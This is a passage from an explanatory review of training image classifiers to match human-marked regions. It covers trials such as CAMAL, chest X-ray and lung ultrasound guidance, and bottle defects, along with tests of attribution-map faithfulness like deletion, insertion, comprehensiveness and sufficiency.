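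The experiments used six networks on three collections: breast ultrasound scans with three diagnoses, photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and photographs of 102 kinds of flower. Each of the 18 combinations of network and collection had ten runs on different splits of the data. For a ResNet on breast ultrasound, IoU was 33.8% with segmentation masks and 2.2% with CLIP regions. Accuracy was 83.8% and 82.1% respectively, a difference that wasn't significant.

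These are the averages over all 18 settings. CAMAL has two values because Hundal and colleagues trained it separately for each comparison.

| Training | IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No masks | 7.0% | 85.6% |
| CLIP regions | 5.4% | 87.5% |
| Segmentation masks | 61.3% and 61.1% | 88.8% and 88.7% |

CAMAL's IoU was significantly higher than that of both ordinary training and CLIP regions in every setting. Its accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training in 16 of the 18 settings, significantly so in at least 8. Hundal and colleagues describe the significant cases as a majority. Compared with CLIP regions, CAMAL's accuracy was higher in 9 settings, significantly so in at least 3, and lower in 8. The significance test covered only improvements, so it doesn't show whether any of the losses were significant.

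Segmentation masks raised agreement (IoU) by about 56 points over CLIP regions but accuracy by about 1 point. In an extreme case, the IoU of the vision transformer (ViT) on the pet photographs rose from 7.9% with ordinary training to 79.9%, while its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 84.0%.

Training with the CLIP regions, which serve as a control, raised accuracy by about 1.9 points over ordinary training, compared with 3.1 for segmentation masks, even though the resulting maps matched the outlines slightly worse than those of unguided networks. The CLIP regions lowered IoU in 12 of the 18 settings, and accuracy still rose in 9 of those 12. This doesn't fit well with Hong and colleagues' warning that poor guidance regions can make a model less accurate. Much of the gain may come from having any such penalty in training, though random regions would test this better, since CLIP sometimes finds the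 right place. The figures also come from separate runs, and CAMAL's accuracy differed by up to 2.3 points between its two sets of runs.

The scoring exaggerates the difference in IoU. Hundal and colleagues kept only pixels whose map value was above 0.7, so a faithful map of a network that recognises cats by their faces gets a low score because it leaves most of the cat's outline empty. CAMAL trains the map to fill the outline, so it scores well even if the network's predictions still depend mostly on the face.

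### Removing and restoring pixels

Hundal and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. They blackened pixels in the order of importance given by each network's own map and recorded how the network's confidence fell. They then started from a black picture and restored the pixels in the same order. If a map is faithful, the area under the confidence curve should be small for removal and large for insertion.

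| CAMAL compared with | Area for removal | Area for insertion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP regions | 39% lower | 35.3% higher |
| No masks | 13.6% lower | 6.4% higher |

This is better evidence than IoU because it involves the network's output. It suggests that CAMAL's maps are somewhat more faithful than those of unguided networks, and that CLIP regions made the maps less faithful while average accuracy rose.

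But training targeted Grad-CAM maps, and every scored map also came from Grad-CAM. In the decoy experiments, scores improved most for the explanation method used in training, so a fair test of CAMAL needs a different explanation method. The removal test could also remove pixels in the same order for both networks. If CAMAL's order made the unguided network lose confidence just as quickly, CAMAL would have improved the map and not the network's reasons.

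Better maps can matter to users even when accuracy doesn't change. In an online study by Schramowski and colleagues, 106 people watched a simulated model's accuracy rise from 50% to 100%. Trust rose among those who saw no explanations and those whose explanations settled on the correct rule, but it didn't rise significantly among those whose explanations settled on a wrong rule. Hundal and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could make a biased or mistaken system look more trustworthy than it is.

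### Boxes on chest X-rays at four strengths

Other trials from 2026 use regions tied more closely to a diagnosis or a defect. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained networks to recognise seven conditions on chest X-rays, using boxes that radiologists had drawn. They tried seven versions of the correction loss at weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

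As the penalty's weight rose, median accuracy stayed about the same, but the mean drifted down and the results became more spread out, so a strong penalty harmed some of the networks. In the one case that Faruqui and Dubey show in detail, fluid around the lung, correction lowered peak validation accuracy by about 1 point.

The effect on agreement depended on the measure. They used three:

- Annotation coverage is the share of boxes in which the map highlights at least 1% of the pixels.
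- Top-saliency precision is the share of the map's strongest pixels that lie inside the boxes.
- All-saliency precision is the share of the whole map's values that lies inside the boxes, much like the energy score.

A higher weight raised all-saliency precision and lowered the other two measures. Faruqui and Dubey interpret this as a trade-off between broad and focused maps, which doctors could adjust to their needs. But the training loss was exactly 1 minus top-saliency precision, so a higher weight should have raised that measure, but the measure fell. This may be because the published loss uses a hard threshold, so, as with RES, a smoother version must have guided training if the loss had any effect. Whatever the cause, a researcher could report that stronger correction made agreement better or worse, depending on the measure.

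### The lining of the lung

Almsouti, Mecharbat and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-Aware and Anatomy-Guided Learning for Lung Ultrasound Video Classification*, used 1,886 ultrasound videos from 219 patients. Their network had to distinguish healthy lungs, B-lines (bright vertical streaks caused by fluid), consolidation, and a mixture of B-lines and consolidation. The masks covered the pleural line, the bright line at the lung's surface, because doctors look there first. Four doctors marked points on the videos, a segmentation model turned the points into masks, and a second network extended the masks to more videos.

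This trial guided a transformer's attention weights, so it isn't a direct test of attribution maps. The network has several attention heads, each of which can attend to different regions. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 score over the four classes.

| Guidance | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 62.8% |
| Three of six heads, middle layer | 65.7% |
| Three of six heads, last layer | 65.2% |
| All six heads, last layer | 62.8% |

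The best version beat the unguided network in all five data splits, with a *p*-value of 0.0625. A two-sided test of this kind can't give a lower value with five splits, so the result couldn't have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. The scores are also slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same videos to choose each network's best training round and to score it.

Guiding all six heads removed the gain. Almsouti and colleagues think this stopped the network from using evidence outside the mask. That is plausible, because B-lines start at the pleural line but run to the bottom of the scan, so the mask leaves out most of each B-line. Leaving some heads unguided is a simple way to allow for an incomplete mask.

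The only evidence of mask agreement is example pictures, in which the guided attention is closer to the pleural line. After further training on a second collection of lung videos, the attention stayed near the line. But the fully retrained network was no better than one trained directly on that collection. Its F1 was 46.1% against 46.0% for judging severity and 71.7% against 72.7% for detecting COVID.

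### Broken bottles

A defect mask is about as close as a person can get to marking the right reason for calling a bottle defective, because it marks the defect itself. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) used 209 photographs of good bottles and 63 of broken or contaminated ones, with exact masks of the defects. In some runs they added 60 artificial pictures of defects, which had no masks.

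Guided training pushes the average of a network's internal activations towards the mask. Localisation is the probability that the map gives a random defect pixel a higher value than a random pixel elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. The arrows show the change from ordinary to guided training.

| Network and pictures | Localisation, trained map | Localisation, Grad-CAM | Classification AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
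| ResNet50, real | 0.464 → 0.550 | 0.543 → 0.579 | 0.834 → 0.774 |
| EfficientNet, real and artificial | 0.531 → 0.627 | 0.752 → 0.772 | 0.975 → 0.977 |
| MobileNet, real | 0.563 → 0.585 | 0.623 → 0.623 | 0.962 → 0.971 |
| ConvNeXt, real | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.877 → 0.877 | 1.000 → 1.000 |

Localisation in the trained map improved significantly in 4 of 8 settings. Localisation in Grad-CAM improved significantly only for ResNet50, which is another sign of overfitting to the map used in training. Classification didn't change significantly in any setting. In the first row of the table, the network with the largest relative gain in localisation became somewhat worse at telling good bottles from bad.

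Each result comes from five runs, with only 9 to 12 defective bottles per run for measuring localisation, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect on classification. Some of the networks also had little or no room to improve. The training and test bottles come from the same collection, and nobody had identified a shortcut that correction could remove. The trial therefore can't show whether the guided networks would do better on bottles photographed elsewhere.

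## Tests that hide pixels or show only the marked ones

An attribution map can match a mask even if the prediction doesn't depend on the pixels they share. A more direct test changes the pixels and records how the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the copyright tag out of horse photographs. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argue that the regions people mark cannot establish what caused a prediction. For example, a network may recognise a car partly by the road under it.

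### Four ways to measure the effect of pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two tests that Hundal and colleagues later ran on CAMAL's maps. Deletion removes pixels from the most to the least important, and insertion adds them in the same order to a blank or blurred picture. A good map gives a small area under the probability curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a single region. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used them for text, where annotators mark words, but the formulas also work for pixels. Let *m*(*x*) be the model's probability for its predicted class on picture *x*, and let *r* be the region:

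$$\begin{aligned}
\text{comprehensiveness}&=m(x)-m(x\text{ without }r)\\
\text{sufficiency}&=m(x)-m(r\text{ alone})
\end{aligned}$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence without the region, and negative if it becomes more confident. Sufficiency is best when it is low, because the region alone then gives nearly the same probability as the whole picture. (Some papers reverse the direction. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) higher sufficiency is better, and in *DEX-AR* (2026) a higher deletion score is better.)

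Suppose a picture has four equal parts, and a map ranks them in the order sail, hull, water, sky. The test hides a part by filling it with grey.

| Visible parts | Probability of "boat" |
|---|---|
| all four | 0.9 |
| hull, water, sky | 0.5 |
| water, sky | 0.2 |
| sky | 0.1 |
| none | 0.1 |
| sail | 0.6 |
| sail, hull | 0.8 |
| sail, hull, water | 0.9 |

Deletion gives the probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.325. Insertion gives 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, with an area of 0.70. If a person's mask covers the sail and hull, its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

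When a person has marked the region, the test measures whether the model uses it. No attribution map is involved, so a bad map can't distort the result. If an explanation method chose the region, the test instead measures how faithful that method's map is.

Even in text, the words that influence a model differ from those people mark. DeYoung and colleagues compared two ways of scoring words for the same trained models. Attention weights matched the human marks better than LIME on five of seven datasets, but LIME's words had higher comprehensiveness on all seven, meaning that removing them lowered the model's confidence in its prediction more.

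### Classifying a picture from 5% of its pixels

Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested people and a network on the same regions. The researchers, most of them at the Dresden University of Technology, took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They kept 5% of each picture visible and blackened the rest, choosing the visible part in four ways:

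- Gaze: the places where 25 people had looked longest while classifying the picture.
- Drawing: the area that most of the same people included when they outlined the relevant region.
- Grad-CAM: the strongest part of the network's Grad-CAM map.
- XRAI: the strongest part of a map that divides the picture into segments and ranks them by integrated gradients.

In the second of two classification experiments, 24 new participants read a label and then decided whether it matched the visible region. Wrong labels came from the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network, a ResNet-152, chose among 365 kinds of scene, and its answer counted as correct if the true class was among its top five guesses. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

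| Region shown | People: all | People: objects | People: landscapes | Network: all | Network: objects | Network: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 92.3 | 96.0 | 87.1 | 13.3 | 35 | 5 |
| Drawing | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.6 | 31.7 | 80 | 15 |
| Grad-CAM | 88.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 15.0 | 30 | 15 |
| XRAI | 85.6 | 92.5 | 80.6 | 16.7 | 50 | 0 |

Only the ranking of the regions can be compared between people and the network, because guessing is right 50% of the time in the human task and about 1.4% of the time in the network's.

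Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the machine-made regions. Both did better with XRAI on objects and with Grad-CAM on landscapes. But the evidence on landscapes is weak, because the network's 15% is only three of 20 pictures and the difference between the methods wasn't significant for people in this experiment. The network recognised none of the indoor scenes with any kind of region. When the researchers showed it larger regions, XRAI worked best for indoor scenes from about 25% of the picture upwards, although people had found XRAI's small indoor regions the hardest.

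The disagreement about human regions is much clearer. People did equally well with gaze and drawing, but the network was more than twice as accurate with drawing. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered blobs of the gaze regions reduced the network's accuracy, while people could ignore the odd shapes. They did not test this, but they suggest doing so by giving machine-made regions the same blobs.

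The network also did better with people's drawings than with either map of its own reasons. So its Grad-CAM maps didn't find the most useful 5% of the picture, and low mask agreement could be partly due to errors in the map. But this test measures only sufficiency. The network can often recognise a lighthouse from the part people outlined, but it may not rely on that part when given the whole picture.

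People's drawings aren't always the best guide, even for other people. Müller and colleagues describe an experiment by a different Zhang and colleagues (2019), in which people ranked 50 segments of a scene by relevance, putting the main object first and leaving out the surroundings. Other people then needed fewer segments to recognise the scene when the order came from a network's explanation than when it came from the human ranking.

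### Overlap in a study with 7,810 participants

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, found much more agreement. They ran 79 experiments with 7,810 participants, but on only 25 pictures. They combined six measures of which places matter to human vision, rather than having people outline the relevant pixels. For three of these, people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a dot had moved, and reproduced a dot's position from memory. The other three were existing eye-tracking data from free viewing and two search tasks.

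Correlations between the six kinds of map ranged from 0.14 to 0.86. Langlois and colleagues extracted the component the maps share and compared it with attribution maps from several networks. The most similar attribution map, with a correlation of 0.71, came from AlexNet, an old and simple network, and a smoothed form of guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes input gradients but discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Maps from Grad-CAM and related methods had an average correlation of only 0.27 with the shared component.

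A high correlation may partly reflect what is in the picture rather than the network's reasons. Langlois and colleagues report that their maps predicted human selectivity about as well as older saliency models that use no deep network. People and explanation methods may both pick out contours and objects, whatever the classifier relies on.

Their masking experiments are stronger evidence. They multiplied each picture by a map, which darkened the areas where the map had low values, and used another picture's map as a control. People who saw the masked picture for a fifth of a second described it more accurately when the map belonged to that picture. Networks also classified pictures better with the correct map than with a swapped one, for every kind of human map.

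These results are compatible with the Dresden study because the comparisons differ. Langlois and colleagues tested whether a human map for a picture is better than one for another picture, while Müller and colleagues tested which of several maps for the same picture is best. A gaze map can easily beat a map from another picture and still be much worse than a drawn one.

The tests also use different scores. Langlois and colleagues took the network's top class for the full picture, found its rank *r* among the *N* classes after masking, and computed *N*/(*r* + *N*). A fall from first to 100th place out of 1,000 only lowers this score from 0.999 to 0.91, but it counts as a failure in a top-five test. Graded darkening also keeps more of the picture than blacking out 95% of it.

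The two studies reached similar conclusions about gaze. Langlois and colleagues found that the correct map helped networks less when it came from eye tracking than when it showed recognisable patches. Regions collected from people therefore contain information that networks can use, but the amount depends on the collection method.

### Deleting what experts marked

Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, tested the opposite change by removing the region people had marked and keeping the rest of the picture. Their labels describe how a photograph is arranged, such as "diagonal", "symmetric" or "center". For each of 1,327 combinations of picture and label, three experts trained in art or design marked the regions that explained why the label applied. The researchers combined the three experts' masks mainly by majority vote.

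They then replaced regions of pictures with either a blur or the picture's average colour, and gave the altered pictures to a ResNet-50 that had learned the labels without any masks. They recorded how far this lowered the label's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. The table also gives each region's Dice score with the experts' mask (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas).

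| Region deleted | Share of picture | Dice with experts | Drop with blur | Drop with average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' mask | 28% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2.03 |
| Random, same area | 28% | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Edges | 32% | 0.45 | 1.10 | 2.25 |
| Predicted by a U-Net | 32% | 0.60 | 1.16 | 2.80 |
| Best three SAM segments | 17% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.31 |
| Three SAM segments chosen by a template | 39% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 1.75 |
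| Whole picture | 100% | 0.41 | 2.31 | 4.08 |

Deleting the experts' regions had five to six times the effect of deleting random regions of equal area. The classifier was trained without the masks, so this is good evidence that the experts marked something it uses. But the random regions may be too weak a control, because they are probably scattered pixels, like the random masks elsewhere in the study, and a network can often recover those from their neighbours. A human mask from another picture would be a fairer comparison. Deleting edges had slightly more effect than deleting the experts' regions, though it also removed slightly more of the picture.

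The U-Net was trained to predict human masks, but on average 39% of its mask lay outside the experts'. Yet deleting its regions lowered the logit by 2.80, compared with 2.03 for the experts' regions, and its masks were only 12% larger. Dadras and colleagues also point out that the template's segments had more effect than the best three segments, despite a lower Dice score. That comparison is less informative because the template's segments covered more than twice the area.

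They conclude that the regions people select and the regions that affect the classifier are related "but not interchangeable". Agreement with people can be measured without running a classifier. Functional relevance, the effect of a region on the output, is specific to one classifier and may change with retraining. For the label "horizontal", experts often marked opposite sides of the same horizon. Two such masks may share no pixels, but deleting the pixels in either one could remove the horizon and have much the same effect on the output.

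A region can also be functionally relevant without being the right reason, as the copyright tag was for the Fisher vector model.

For a corrected model, it helps to measure the effect of deleting pixels both inside and outside the mask. For models that outline objects, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) deletes the most highlighted pixels inside the target mask and, separately, those outside it, then divides the outside effect by the inside effect. Researchers could delete the same pixels before and after correcting a model to see whether it had become less sensitive to the background, but they would still have to decide whether the background was valid evidence.

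### What replaces the missing pixels

A deleted pixel must be replaced with something, and the altered picture may look like nothing in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region on a plain canvas, which a network may classify as a balloon. They use a blurred canvas for insertion to avoid the region's sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

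In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), Picard, Boissin and colleagues compared more than 15 explanation methods on ImageNet pictures and found that the methods' ranking on the deletion test depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. The choice of replacement matters even in a linear model. Suppose the output is three times the brightness of pixel A plus the brightness of pixel B, with A at 0.1 and B at 0.9. Blackening A lowers the output by 0.3 and blackening B lowers it by 0.9, so B seems more important. Brightening each pixel by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, so A seems more important. Both results are correct, but the first measures the effect of removing all of a pixel's brightness and the second measures the effect of changing it slightly.

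Insertion gave more stable rankings, but this was because high scores went mainly to maps that quickly made the picture look normal again. About 80% of the score came from steps where the pictures were very unlike the training data. Picard and colleagues found that none of the common replacements they tested removed the information while keeping the picture realistic. They therefore generated replacement images that leave the network's second-to-last layer inactive, which improved the trade-off between the two.

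Another remedy, a test called ROAR, is to remove the pixels from the training pictures too and retrain the network. The altered test pictures then resemble the training pictures, but the retrained network is a different model and may learn to use evidence that the original did not. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking faithfulness with either ROAR or insertion and deletion, and treats overlap with regions marked by experts as a separate check.

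### Evidence that appears twice

Deleting a region may have no effect because the rest of the picture contains the same information. Suppose a second boat classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.9 if the sail, the hull or both are visible, and 0.1 otherwise.

| Region | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Sail | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Hull | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
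| Sail and hull | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

Comprehensiveness alone suggests that neither the sail nor the hull matters, although the classifier uses nothing else. Sufficiency reveals that either part is enough.

This problem is common with human marks because people often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected complete marks for some of their test texts. If an annotator marks only the sail, deleting it has no effect on this classifier's output, and someone might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores the sail. Deleting only one copy of a repeated watermark can likewise fail to reveal that a classifier relies on it.

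### Scores that rank methods differently

Nobody knows the true importance of every pixel in a trained network, so every test of an attribution map is a proxy. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) examined how consistent these tests are. They used mosaics of four pictures, two from the target class, and assumed that evidence for the class should lie in those two. One of their scores, precision, is the energy score with the two target pictures as the mask. Another, specificity, measures how much of the attribution on the other two pictures is negative.

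Each score ranked the explanation methods fairly consistently from one ImageNet mosaic to the next, with agreement between 0.49 and 0.85 (1 is perfect and 0 is random). But different scores usually gave different rankings, and no method did well on all of them. B-cos maps, for example, had high precision, but their specificity was close to zero because they contain almost no negative values. Fresz and colleagues judged by eye how much the rankings differed, rather than calculating it. Their scores also don't delete any pixels, so they can't show how often deletion and insertion disagree.

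They also explain how a map could get a misleadingly high score. A map that highlights a single pixel in a target picture gets a perfect precision score but gives the user almost no information. If every picture of a class has the same background, a map that highlights the background also scores well, even though the model is biased.

*Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an explanation method on a smooth version of the deletion and insertion tests, so the method's scores on those tests are not independent evidence of faithfulness. Corrected classifiers have a similar problem. VisFIS trains networks to answer from the marked regions alone, so a good sufficiency score afterwards partly reflects training on such inputs.
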